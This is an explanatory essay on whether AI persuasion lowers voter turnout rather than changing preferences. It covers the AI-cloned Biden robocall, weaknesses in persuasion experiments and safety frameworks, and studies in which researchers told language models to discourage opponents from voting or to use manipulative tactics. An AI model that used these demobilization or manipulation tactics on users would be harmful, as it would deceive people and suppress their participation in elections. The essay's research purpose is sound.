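# Measuring whether AI persuasion changes participation rather than preference

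## How does changing whether people vote differ from changing whom they prefer?

Political persuasion is the attempt to influence what people think or do about politics. Campaigns persuade people through speeches, advertisements, canvassing and phone calls, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do so in conversation. Persuasion can change a person's preference, meaning which candidate, party or policy they favour and how strongly. It can also change their participation, meaning whether they act politically, for example by voting, signing a petition or donating. Either can change without the other, as when a voter keeps the same opinion of the candidates but decides to stay home. Most experiments on persuasion by language models have measured only preference.

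Turnout is the share of a group that votes in an election. Mobilization is an increase in participation caused by a message or contact. Demobilization is a decrease in participation caused the same way, whether or not preference changes. Political scientists use the term differential turnout when a message affects the turnout of one side's supporters differently from the other's.

Because these definitions require the message to cause the change, a person who would have stayed home anyway does not count as demobilized. Researchers measuring demobilization therefore have to compare people who got the message with similar people who did not. The definitions do not depend on intent, so a message written to inform voters or win them over can still demobilize some of them.

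### An election with 1,000 voters

Suppose a town has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 500 favour Party X and 500 favour Party Y. On each side 60% vote, so the count is 300 to 300, and the other 400 people stay home.

If a campaigner for X persuades ten of Y's active voters to switch, a 300–300 tie becomes a 310–290 win for X, a margin of 20. A second campaigner, starting from the same tie, converts nobody but keeps 20 of Y's voters at home, so X wins 300–280, also by 20. The second campaigner had to affect twice as many people because a conversion takes a vote from Y and adds one to X, while an abstention only takes one from Y. Demobilization still takes less effort wherever keeping an opponent's supporter at home is less than half as hard as converting one.

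The two victories look the same in the count, but only the first changed anyone's preference. After the conversions, 510 people favour X, whereas after the abstentions the town is still split 500 to 500, so a pollster who asked all 1,000 voters which party they favoured would find no change.

A message can also discourage voters on both sides equally. If 20 voters on each side stay home, the count is 280 to 280. Turnout falls from 60% to 56%, but the margin and people's preferences don't change.

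| What happens | Favour X / Y | Votes for X / Y | Margin | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 / 500 | 300 / 300 | 0 | 60% |
| Ten active Y voters switch to X | 510 / 490 | 310 / 290 | 20 | 60% |
| Twenty Y voters stay home | 500 / 500 | 300 / 280 | 20 | 58% |
| Twenty voters on each side stay home | 500 / 500 | 280 / 280 | 0 | 56% |
| Ten Y supporters who never vote switch to X | 510 / 490 | 300 / 300 | 0 | 60% |

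The last row shows the reverse of demobilization, a real change in preference that doesn't affect the vote. Ten people now favour X, but none of them votes, so the result is still a tie.

The equal fall leaves the margin unchanged because the parties started level. If X had led by 310 to 290 and each side had lost a tenth of its voters, the count would be 279 to 261. The winner and the vote shares would be the same, but the margin would shrink from 20 votes to 18.

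### Three routes to abstention

People miss elections for reasons such as illness and long shifts at work. A persuasive message can't do much about those, but it can influence what people believe, and three beliefs or attitudes lead fairly directly to staying home.

The first is indifference between the options. The voter does not mind who wins, because the candidates look alike to her or nothing she cares about seems to depend on the result. An advertisement claiming that both candidates would raise the same taxes encourages this indifference. A carefully balanced comparison might do so too, if it leaves a voter who mildly preferred one candidate with no preference.

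A voter who is disgusted with politics wants nothing to do with the contest, but she may still have a clear favourite. The usual name for the outlook behind this disgust is political cynicism, the belief that politicians and political institutions are generally dishonest or self-serving.

Other people know whom they want to win, and may approve of voting in general, but believe their own vote won't change anything. They lack part of what political scientists call political efficacy, the belief that one can understand politics and that taking part makes a difference. Telling them that one side is certain to win can be enough to keep them at home.

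Indifference is the only one of the three that works through preference. The definition of preference includes its strength, so a voter who goes from having a firm favourite to having none has changed her preference, and a survey with a fine enough scale could detect that. Disgust and futility can keep a voter at home without changing her answer to "whom do you favour, and how strongly?"

### The calculus of voting

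A short equation from political science shows where each route does its work. Theorists in the 1960s had arrived at an awkward conclusion: voting usually costs a person more than she can expect to get back, so it looks irrational to vote at all. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, set out to resolve the paradox. In its usual form their equation is:

R = pB − C + D

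R is the voter's net reward for voting, and she votes if it is above zero. B is the benefit to her if her side wins instead of the other. The chance that her vote decides the election is p, so pB is the expected benefit of her vote. C is the cost of voting, mostly time and trouble. D is her sense of civic duty, the satisfaction of having voted whatever the result.

A voter who would pay $5,000 for her side to win, and who thinks her vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election, has a pB of $5. If voting takes time she values at $10 and doing her duty is worth $8 to her, her net benefit from voting is $5 − $10 + $8 = $3, so she votes.

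Any one of three changes can now keep her home. If a message makes her nearly indifferent, so that B falls to $1,000, then pB is $1 and the sum is −1. If she comes to think that the chance of a decisive vote is one in 10,000, pB is 50 cents and the sum is −1.50. If disgust with politics halves her sense of duty to $4, the sum is −1. Someone who saw only that she stayed home could not tell which term had changed.

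The routes do not correspond exactly to the terms. Disgust acts mainly on D, but a voter who decides that all politicians are equally crooked also loses some of her B, so her disgust becomes partly indifference. A message can also raise C, or what the voter believes C to be, without changing any attitude, for example by falsely reporting four-hour queues or giving the wrong address for the polling place.

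The voter in the example also greatly overestimates p. In a national election, one chance in ten million is a more sensible guess, and at those odds even a $100,000 stake in the result adds only one cent to the expected value of voting. If everyone knew this, B and p would hardly matter, and cost and duty would explain nearly all the differences between voters and non-voters. The equation is more useful when p means the voter's own estimate, which can be far too high. An accurate answer to the question "will my vote decide this?" could therefore keep someone at home who would otherwise have voted.

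Critics make the more basic objection that D can make the theory fit any evidence. If a researcher infers a strong sense of duty from the fact that somebody voted, the equation explains nothing. The objection is fair, but researchers can address it by measuring duty separately, for example by asking people about it before the election. The objection does not apply to sorting messages by the term they act on, which is a more modest use of the equation.

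### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known attempt to demobilize voters with AI took place in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned nearly 10,000 automated calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, and falsified the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat.

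The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) reproduces the full script, which contains no criticism of Biden and no praise for a rival. The speaker assumes that the listener is a Democrat and should remain one. The voice said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and then, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

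The first of those lines adds a false cost by suggesting that voting in the primary uses up a person's vote for November. The second is about p, since it claims that a vote on Tuesday will not count for anything. The script also presented party loyalty, which would normally bring people out to vote, as a reason to stay home. A listener could believe all of it and still like Biden as much as before.

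Kramer admitted to the calls. He argued in court that he wanted to warn the country about AI, and that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional place in the calendar, and Biden had stayed off the ballot, though he won as a write-in. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

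Kramer did worse outside the criminal courts. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined him $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and three voters who had received the call also sued him. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the factual claims against him as conceded. The judge's order of November 21, 2025, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and barred Kramer from doing the same thing again anywhere in the country. The League won on all four of its claims, including one under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Kramer told AP that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the fine.

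All three of those voters recognized the call as a fake and voted. Kramer was still liable, because the Voting Rights Act forbids even an attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce people out of voting. The judgment is therefore good evidence that somebody used AI to try to demobilize voters, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked. Any effect would also have been hard to detect, since if one recipient in 50 had stayed home, the loss would have been about 200 votes scattered across the state.

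### How many voters consult chatbots

Discouraging people from voting is a tactic older than voice cloning. A Trump campaign official described some of the campaign's 2016 advertising as voter suppression. Kramer's recording gave every listener the same message and could not answer questions, whereas a chatbot adapts to the person, who usually starts the conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot race by race with ChatGPT. The chatbot's replies included a statement that it shouldn't tell him how to vote.

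He is still in a minority. About half of American adults have used a chatbot: 49%, up from 33% in 2024, as Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported from Pew Research Center data. Far fewer have used one for an election, and how many depends heavily on the wording of the question:

- In October 2026, 8% of 5,273 adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.
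- In late September, 21% of 2,140 adults said that they had used *or planned to use* AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for the polling centre AP-NORC. For deciding whom to vote for, the figure was 10%.
- In April, 56% of 1,000 adults said that they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally.

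These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Pew's covered current use for one set of elections, AP-NORC's included people's plans, and Verasight's covered politics of any kind at any time. Pew's 8% is the most cautious figure for exposure during a campaign, and it is still roughly 20 million people. Adults under 50 are more exposed, with 11% saying yes compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over.

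What people ask the chatbot for also matters, because some requests bear on preference and others on participation. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news article on the same survey, reports that 76% of the election users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, and the same share had practical questions about registration, polling places and voting by mail. A wrong answer to one of those practical questions makes voting harder without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. This group has only 427 people, so each percentage could be off by nearly six points either way.

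These figures give a sense of scale, though none of them shows that chatbots affect turnout. In the town of 1,000 voters, Pew's 8% would be 80 people, of whom 48 would normally vote. If their conversations lowered their turnout by five percentage points, 44 would vote. If each party lost two votes, the election would still be tied. If all four lost votes came from supporters of Party Y, X would win by 300 to 296, even though nobody had changed their mind about either party.

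## Why can a study of opinion change miss a fall in participation?

In the example above, four of the town's voters stopped voting without changing their minds about either party. The standard AI persuasion experiment would have missed this because it measures only preference.

### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people online, usually through a paid survey platform, and choose a political statement for each of them.
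2. Each person rates their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100.
3. A computer assigns people at random. Some talk to a model with instructions to argue for the statement. The rest form a neutral control, meaning a group that gets no persuasion or has a chat on an unrelated topic.
4. Everyone rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the average final ratings of the two groups, usually after adjusting for people's first ratings.

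If the persuaded group averages 61 at the end and the control group averages 52, the effect is nine points. The control group matters because some people give a different answer the second time even when nobody tries to persuade them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) applied this design to 76,977 adults in the UK, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the same statements again, explained any change and answered questions about the conversation. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The outcomes described in the article do not include participation.

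*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured opinion on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot that argued for college funding for undocumented immigrants, watched a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. They then rated three statements about the policy. The chatbot raised average support by 0.36 of a scale point, about as much as the teacher did, and 0.21 of a point remained five weeks later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, with one question on each issue straight after the chat or advertisement.

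In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models, crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers were. In three of the four experiments, they recorded the average of three 0–100 ratings of a British policy, and the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Donating is a behaviour, and the researchers could have seen it fall as well as rise. But giving to a children's charity is not a political act, and none of the four experiments had voting as its main outcome.

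### What the ratings leave out

The simplest reason is that the researchers don't measure participation. Suppose they recruit two groups of 1,000 people, both split evenly between the parties like the town. In the control group, 60% of each side vote, so the parties tie again. In the other group, a chatbot persuades 40 of Y's supporters to switch to X, so 540 people favour X and 460 favour Y. But the chat also puts X's supporters off politics, and only half of them vote, while 60% of Y's supporters still do. X now loses by 270 votes to 276. A researcher who recorded only preference would report that the chat helped X by four percentage points.

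Chen and colleagues come close to this problem when they convert attitudes into votes, counting a lasting five-point rise in support for a policy as five "net new votes" per 100 conversations. At $2.39 a conversation, each vote costs about $48, less than half their $100 estimate for ordinary campaign advertising. If only 60% of the people who changed their minds went on to vote, each vote would cost about $80. If the same 100 conversations also kept three existing supporters at home, the campaign would have spent $239 without gaining any votes for the policy's side.

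A preference scale also gives someone who hardly ever votes the same weight as someone who always does. Suppose a chat moves ten people from 40 to 60, an average change of 20 points. If each has a 90% chance of voting, the chat has produced about nine new votes for that side, but if each has a 10% chance, it has produced about one.

Ratings near the middle of the scale are ambiguous in a different way. A voter who drops from 80 to 50 may have become more moderate, seeing good arguments on both sides but still caring about the issue, or she may have stopped caring. Suppose ten voters make this move. Perhaps nine would still vote if they had become more moderate, but only four if they had become indifferent. The researcher records a fall of 30 points either way. The scale measures the change in preference, but not whether the voter has also lost her reason to turn out. Written explanations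 like those Hackenburg and colleagues collected in 2025 could help if someone read them for signs of indifference.

A study can more easily miss a fall in participation when it simplifies its answer scale. Chen and colleagues report averages on a five-point scale and also a yes-or-no version of each answer, in which any support counts as 1 and indifference or opposition counts as 0. If ten of 100 supporters became indifferent, support on the yes-or-no version would fall by ten percentage points, the same as if all ten had become opponents. The five-point averages do separate the two cases, because an indifferent person scores 3 and a firm opponent scores 1.

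### What the comparison hides

Even a study that asks about voting can miss changes in turnout, because averages can hide opposite effects. Suppose a chat raises turnout among 500 supporters of X from 60% to 64% and lowers it among 500 supporters of Y from 60% to 56%. The total is still 600 votes, so the average effect on turnout is zero, but X wins by 320 to 280. Changes in attitude can cancel out in the same way. If supporters' average rating of a policy rises from 70 to 80 and the average among an equal number of opponents falls from 30 to 20, the overall average stays at 50.

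The remedy is to sort people by their original preference and estimate the effect in each group. Researchers already do this for attitudes. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans in 49 subgroups and found a statistically significant AI advantage in 45 of them. The same analysis would work for turnout, although the estimates would be less precise because each subgroup is smaller than the full sample.

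Another difficulty arises when researchers compare two persuasive messages with each other and have no neutral control. Suppose 62% of people vote after talking to Model A and 54% after talking to Model B. The gap is eight points, but its meaning depends on how many would have voted without either chat:

| Turnout without persuasion | Effect of Model A | Effect of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | +8 | 0 |
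| 58% | +4 | −4 |
| 62% | 0 | −8 |
| 66% | −4 | −12 |

In the top row, A mobilizes people and B has no effect. In the bottom row, both models demobilize people, and A looks good only because B demobilizes them more. The data from the two groups fit all four rows equally well. All three studies above had a neutral control, so measuring turnout could have distinguished these cases.

Finally, most researchers take their main measurement within minutes of the chat, but an election may be months away, and effects on opinion fade in the meantime. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when people received a new £1 and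 could choose again.

A belief that fades before an election can still keep people from voting if it makes them miss the registration deadline, so an early measurement does not always overstate the harm. Suppose a chat convinces 100 people that voting is pointless, and the belief fades as fast as the opinions did in the 2026 study. About 15 would still hold it by a distant election, so a survey on the day of the chat would overstate the harm. But if 30 of the 100 had not yet registered and the deadline was the next day, ten of them might miss it. Those ten could not vote even if they regained their enthusiasm a week later.

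### What developers and public institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in both Hackenburg studies, so its published work on persuasion includes very large tests of attitudes and one test of charitable giving. Among developers, Google DeepMind has gone further towards measuring participation.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example through false claims or emotional pressure. They told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and gave another only a hidden goal. The comparison group turned over cards with written arguments instead of talking to a model.

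In the policy experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. Participants believed the groups were real when they made their choices, and learned afterwards that they were fictional. About 40% signed a petition on the side the model argued for when the model was told to manipulate, and 39% when it was given only a goal, compared with 34% after the cards. The donation figures were 15%, 15% and 12%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

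These are measures of political action, so the test improves on ratings alone, but it could still miss a fall in participation. The cards were also one-sided, so there was no neutral control. If the model had produced fewer signatures than the cards, the researchers could not have said whether the model had discouraged people from signing or the cards had encouraged them.

The way the researchers count signatures can also hide a fall in participation. Each participant saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, but the published measure includes only signatures on the side that the model or the cards had argued for. Suppose that, of 100 people who read the cards, 34 sign on the cards' side and 20 sign the opposing petition. Of 100 who talk to the model, 40 sign on its side and 6 sign against it. The published measure would rise from 34 to 40, which would look like successful mobilization,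 even though the total number of people who signed a petition fell from 54 to 46. The figures for the opposing petitions are invented.

The belief measure has a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when a person crosses the midpoint towards the model's side. If the model argues against a policy, a fall in support from 51 to 49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 90 to 55 does not, even though the second person has lost most of her enthusiasm.

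The researchers also recorded how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and attacks on other groups. An automated judge found at least one tactic in 30% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 9% when it was not. The eight tactics don't include a separate category for telling people that taking part is pointless, though some such messages might count as sowing doubt. More frequent manipulation did not reliably make the model more effective, so neither frequency nor effectiveness can be used as a measure of the other.

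### How safety frameworks define the harm

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, likely resulting in severe harm. The company describes this threshold as exploratory.

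The word "behavior" is broad enough to include staying home on election day, but the definition does not mention abstention or disengagement, so a company relying on it would still have to decide whether to test for them. The requirement of severe harm also makes it harder for abstention to qualify, because one lost vote is a small harm that would become severe only when many people stopped voting.

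OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The most serious level, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model able to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their interests. That threshold concerned behaviour, but it fits abstention poorly, because a demobilized voter fails to act and may not have adopted any new belief about the candidates.

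In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service, and added that the risk is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Effects on turnout are particularly hard to evaluate at that stage, because a company would rarely have an election to study in the weeks before a launch.

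OpenAI's position may be changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers the "systemic" risks in the EU's AI Act. This could bring manipulation back under OpenAI's rules, since the voluntary code of practice under the Act deals with it. Akbulut and colleagues describe the European rules as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", and it is debatable whether losing the chance to vote would qualify.

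### The case for measuring attitudes

Researchers still have good reasons to use ratings, most obviously their low cost. Chen and colleagues' figure of $2.39 per conversation covers the participant's pay, the recruitment platform's fee and the cost of running the model. At that price, 2,000 conversations cost less than $5,000, and the results can be ready within days. To measure turnout, researchers have to wait for an election and then find out who voted.

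A study can also detect smaller effects on ratings than on voting, partly because each person's first rating predicts much of the second. If the correlation between them is r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the variance, a statistical measure of spread, by 1 − r². For a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance from 900 to 900 × 0.36 = 324. Voting is a yes-or-no outcome, and if 60% of people vote, its variance in percentage points is 60 × 40 = 2,400. Detecting an effect of the same size on voting would take about seven times as many people, though data on past voting can narrow the gap.

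Studies of opinion change can detect small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring a model's arguments to the individual added only 0.43 of a point to its effect on opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. An effect of that size on turnout would be very hard to detect.

A common scale also lets researchers compare a small model with a large one, or a debater with a chatbot, on hundreds of issues that will never appear on a ballot. Turnout depends much more on the particular election, so a message that keeps people away from a local election might make no difference in a presidential one.

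Measuring attitudes before and after a message, with a control group, gives much better evidence of its effect than asking raters how persuasive it seems. Chen and colleagues criticize an earlier OpenAI test that used such ratings, which rarely match a message's actual effect.

All this supports using ratings to study preference, but ratings are not a substitute for measuring participation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) themselves note, citing earlier petition experiments, that a model's effects on attitudes and on action can be uncorrelated. Researchers could at least add a question to their existing surveys about stated voting likelihood, which is a person's own estimate of the chance that they will vote. The question would take each participant a few seconds, although many people put their chance so close to 100% that their answers leave little room to detect an increase.

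## What have experiments with AI systems found about participation?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote in the 2024 presidential election, had them talk to a language model about the candidates, and then asked again. The researchers instructed the model to discourage participants from voting if they supported the candidate it was arguing against. The experiment is therefore an unusually direct test of whether a language model can make people less likely to vote.

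On average, people whom the model tried to discourage from voting were just as willing to vote afterwards. This is limited evidence that models can't discourage voting, because the experiment had no neutral control and most participants were already certain that they would vote.

### A model with instructions to discourage voting

Participants first rated their candidate preference from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump), and their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. They also named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a pro-Harris or pro-Trump model and gave the model the participant's answers. The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages.

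The model always had the goal of winning the person over to its candidate. It also had to make its own candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. Afterwards the researchers told participants about these goals and reminded them that voting is a right and a responsibility.

| Participants | Model argued for | Goal for voting | Change in stated likelihood (points) | 95% interval |
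|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | Trump | Raise | +2.6 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Harris supporters | Harris | Raise | +2.4 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Harris supporters | Trump | Lower | +0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| Trump supporters | Harris | Lower | +0.2 | −0.7 to 1.2 |

Supporters who were encouraged to vote became a little more likely to say they would. Opponents who were discouraged from voting hardly changed their answers, and the intervals make an average fall of more than about 0.7 points unlikely. A fall of that size is equivalent to seven in every 1,000 people switching from certain to vote to certain not to vote.

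The figures in the last two rows may have been swapped. Lin and colleagues also report the gap between the two models' effects among each candidate's supporters, which was 2.21 points for Trump supporters and 2.13 for Harris supporters. Trump supporters rose by 2.64 points with the pro-Trump model, so they should have risen by about 2.64 − 2.21 = 0.43 with the pro-Harris model. The same subtraction for Harris supporters gives 2.37 − 2.13 = 0.24. The article's supplement gives nearly the same two figures in the opposite order, with 0.23 for Trump supporters and 0.41 for Harris supporters.

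Other details support the printed labels. The sample had 1,047 Trump supporters and 1,259 Harris supporters, so estimates for Trump supporters should be less precise, and the interval printed for them is the wider of the two. The subtraction is also only approximate, because the researchers adjusted the gaps for people's starting likelihood, which differed by about 1.5 points between the two models' participants. The published figures are not enough to confirm the labels, but this matters little to the conclusion because both changes are close to zero.

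### What the opponents would have said anyway

Some of these answers might have changed without any persuasion, because ten minutes of questions about an election could make people more willing to vote, or at least to say they will. If a chat about gardening would have raised the opponents' stated likelihood of voting by one point, then a discouraging chat that raised it by only 0.4 points lowered it by 0.6 relative to the gardening chat. The American experiment had no neutral control, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed without persuasion.

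The researchers did use a neutral control in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where some participants talked to a model that argued for cats over dogs. But the outcomes were attitudes to drugs and to the measure, not willingness to vote.

Comparing the two American groups with each other doesn't isolate the effect of discouraging people from voting. A Trump supporter who got the pro-Trump model heard praise for her candidate and encouragement to vote, while one who got the pro-Harris model heard the case for Harris and discouragement from voting. The 2.2-point gap combines all of these influences. To separate out the discouragement, the researchers would have had to assign it at random among Trump supporters who all heard the same case for Harris.

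Two of the article's reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, raised a related problem in the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The model was instructed to persuade opponents to switch candidates and also to discourage them from voting, which is a mixed message. Lin and colleagues had expected this combination to be the most effective way of moving votes, but they agreed that it may have been counterproductive and left the discouraging instruction out of their later experiments in Canada and Poland.

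A mixed message makes the null result harder to interpret. Suppose the pro-Trump model gives a Harris supporter a new reason to care who wins, which makes her three points more likely to vote, while its discouragement makes her three points less likely. The two effects cancel, so her answer doesn't change even though the discouragement worked. A model whose only task was to discourage her from voting might have succeeded.

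The discouragement may also have been weak. In one example reply that Lin and colleagues print, the model wrote that it would question the value of voting, but the rest of the message was about Trump's judicial appointments. One reply is weak evidence, but the conversations lasted only three short rounds, which left little time for either goal.

### People who were already certain to vote

The median stated likelihood before the conversation was 100 on both sides, so at least half of each candidate's supporters were already at the top of the scale and could not report an increase (a ceiling effect). The averages of 2.4 and 2.6 therefore understate how much the encouragement affected people who started below 100.

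The ceiling would not hide a fall, because someone who starts at 100 can still give a lower answer. If the discouragement had persuaded many committed voters to stay home, the averages would have fallen. This is the best reason to take the null result seriously. It rules out a large effect, at least on what people say right after a short chat.

The result does not rule out a small effect, and there is a hint of one among voters who started at 100, certain they would vote. Among Trump supporters in this group, those who talked to the pro-Trump model ended 0.8 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris model (interval 0.1 to 1.5). The corresponding gap among Harris supporters was 0.5 points (interval 0.1 to 1.0). Since nobody who started at 100 could go up, the gaps must mean that people fell further after talking to the model that argued against their candidate and discouraged them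 from voting.

That could be demobilization, or some decline may be normal and the encouraging model may have prevented part of it. People's answers to a question like this vary slightly from one moment to the next, and the answer of someone at the top of the scale can only go down.

Grouping people by their first answer can make them seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose 100 people each have a 95% chance of voting, but each time they are asked to estimate it, a random half say 100 and the rest say 90. A researcher asks them twice, with nothing in between. Each group splits evenly between the two answers the second time, so the average falls from 100 to 95 among those who first said 100 and rises from 90 to 95 among those who first said 90. One group seems to have lost interest and the other to have gained it, but nobody has changed their mind, and the average for all 100 people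 is 95 both times. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In Canada, supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney who started at 100 dropped by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.3) after talking to a model that praised him and urged them to vote. This was probably something like regression to the mean, which is how Lin and colleagues explain similar dips in Poland. There is no obvious reason why encouragement from their own side would put these supporters off, and the drop was no longer statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run.

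Random variation probably also explains some of the increase among Carney supporters who started below 100. Their scores rose by 5.4 points after the same conversations, which Lin and colleagues describe as an effect of the model. But if random variation lowers scores that started at 100, it also raises scores that started below, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase is noise.

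A neutral control group deals with both problems. Control participants who started at 100 would fall too, so if they fell by 1.2 points and discouraged participants who started at 100 fell by 2.0, the effect of the discouragement would be −0.8. Drift distorts the average for a whole group less than the average for people at one end of the scale, because upward and downward drifts cancel out, as they did in the example. Researchers still need a control group for whole-group averages if taking part in the survey changes what people say about voting.

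### Results without the discouraging instruction

In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a model that supported either Carney or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The model still encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote. It was instructed to leave the other candidate's supporters as likely to vote as before and to say nothing that encouraged them to vote. For half the participants, the model could not use facts.

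When the AI used facts, Carney supporters who heard the case for Carney ended 0.5 points higher on voting likelihood than those who heard the case for Poilievre (interval −1.7 to 2.7). Poilievre supporters who heard the case for Poilievre ended 1.6 points higher than those who heard the case for Carney (−0.9 to 4.0). Neither difference is statistically significant.

These figures give a rough idea of what opponents do when nobody discourages them. If half of the Carney supporters started at 100, the falls and rises above average out to an increase of about 2.1 points after the pro-Carney chats. The other model's participants ended about half a point lower, so they would have risen by around 1.7. If 70% started at 100, the two increases would be about 0.8 and 0.3. American opponents, who did hear discouragement, rose by 0.2 and 0.4. So if Americans and Canadians would change by similar amounts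 without discouragement, the discouragement might have had no effect, or it might have reduced the rise by around a point and a half. This calculation spans two countries and two elections, so it can't replace a control group, but it shows how much the estimated effect depends on what a control group would have done.

The Polish experiment tested four versions of the model on 2,118 people: the full one, one without facts, one that did not tailor its arguments to the person, and one with only minimal instructions about style. The full version raised voting likelihood among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate, by 4.4 points compared with the model that argued against him (1.0 to 7.8). Among supporters of Karol Nawrocki, his conservative rival, the corresponding figure was −2.0 points (−6.1 to 2.0).

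The other versions show no clearer pattern. For Trzaskowski supporters, the estimates are about +0.9 without facts, −0.8 without tailoring and −1.6 with minimal instructions. For Nawrocki supporters they are −0.1, +2.4 and +3.8, so the version with the lowest of these estimates in one group has the highest in the other. All eight estimates range from −2.0 to +4.4 and average a little under one point. There is no obvious reason for their order, so most of the variation is probably chance.

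Preference moved much more consistently than voting likelihood. The full versions of the models moved people about ten points apart on the candidate scale in both Canada and Poland, compared with about three in the United States. Yet the United States was the only country where both sides' supporters showed a clear difference in voting likelihood, the opposite of what the preference results alone would suggest.

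Vargiu and Nai (2025) concluded in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that accompanied the article, that the models were better at persuading opponents than at mobilizing supporters. The results from Canada and Poland fit that conclusion. In the United States the two effects were of similar size, although a one-point change in preference and a one-point change in voting likelihood do not convert into votes at the same rate.

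### What the study says about irregular voters

A message can change turnout only among people who might or might not vote. Someone who has voted in every election for 30 years will probably vote again whatever a chatbot tells her, and someone who has never voted can't be made to vote less. Only a minority of the people in this study fall between these two extremes.

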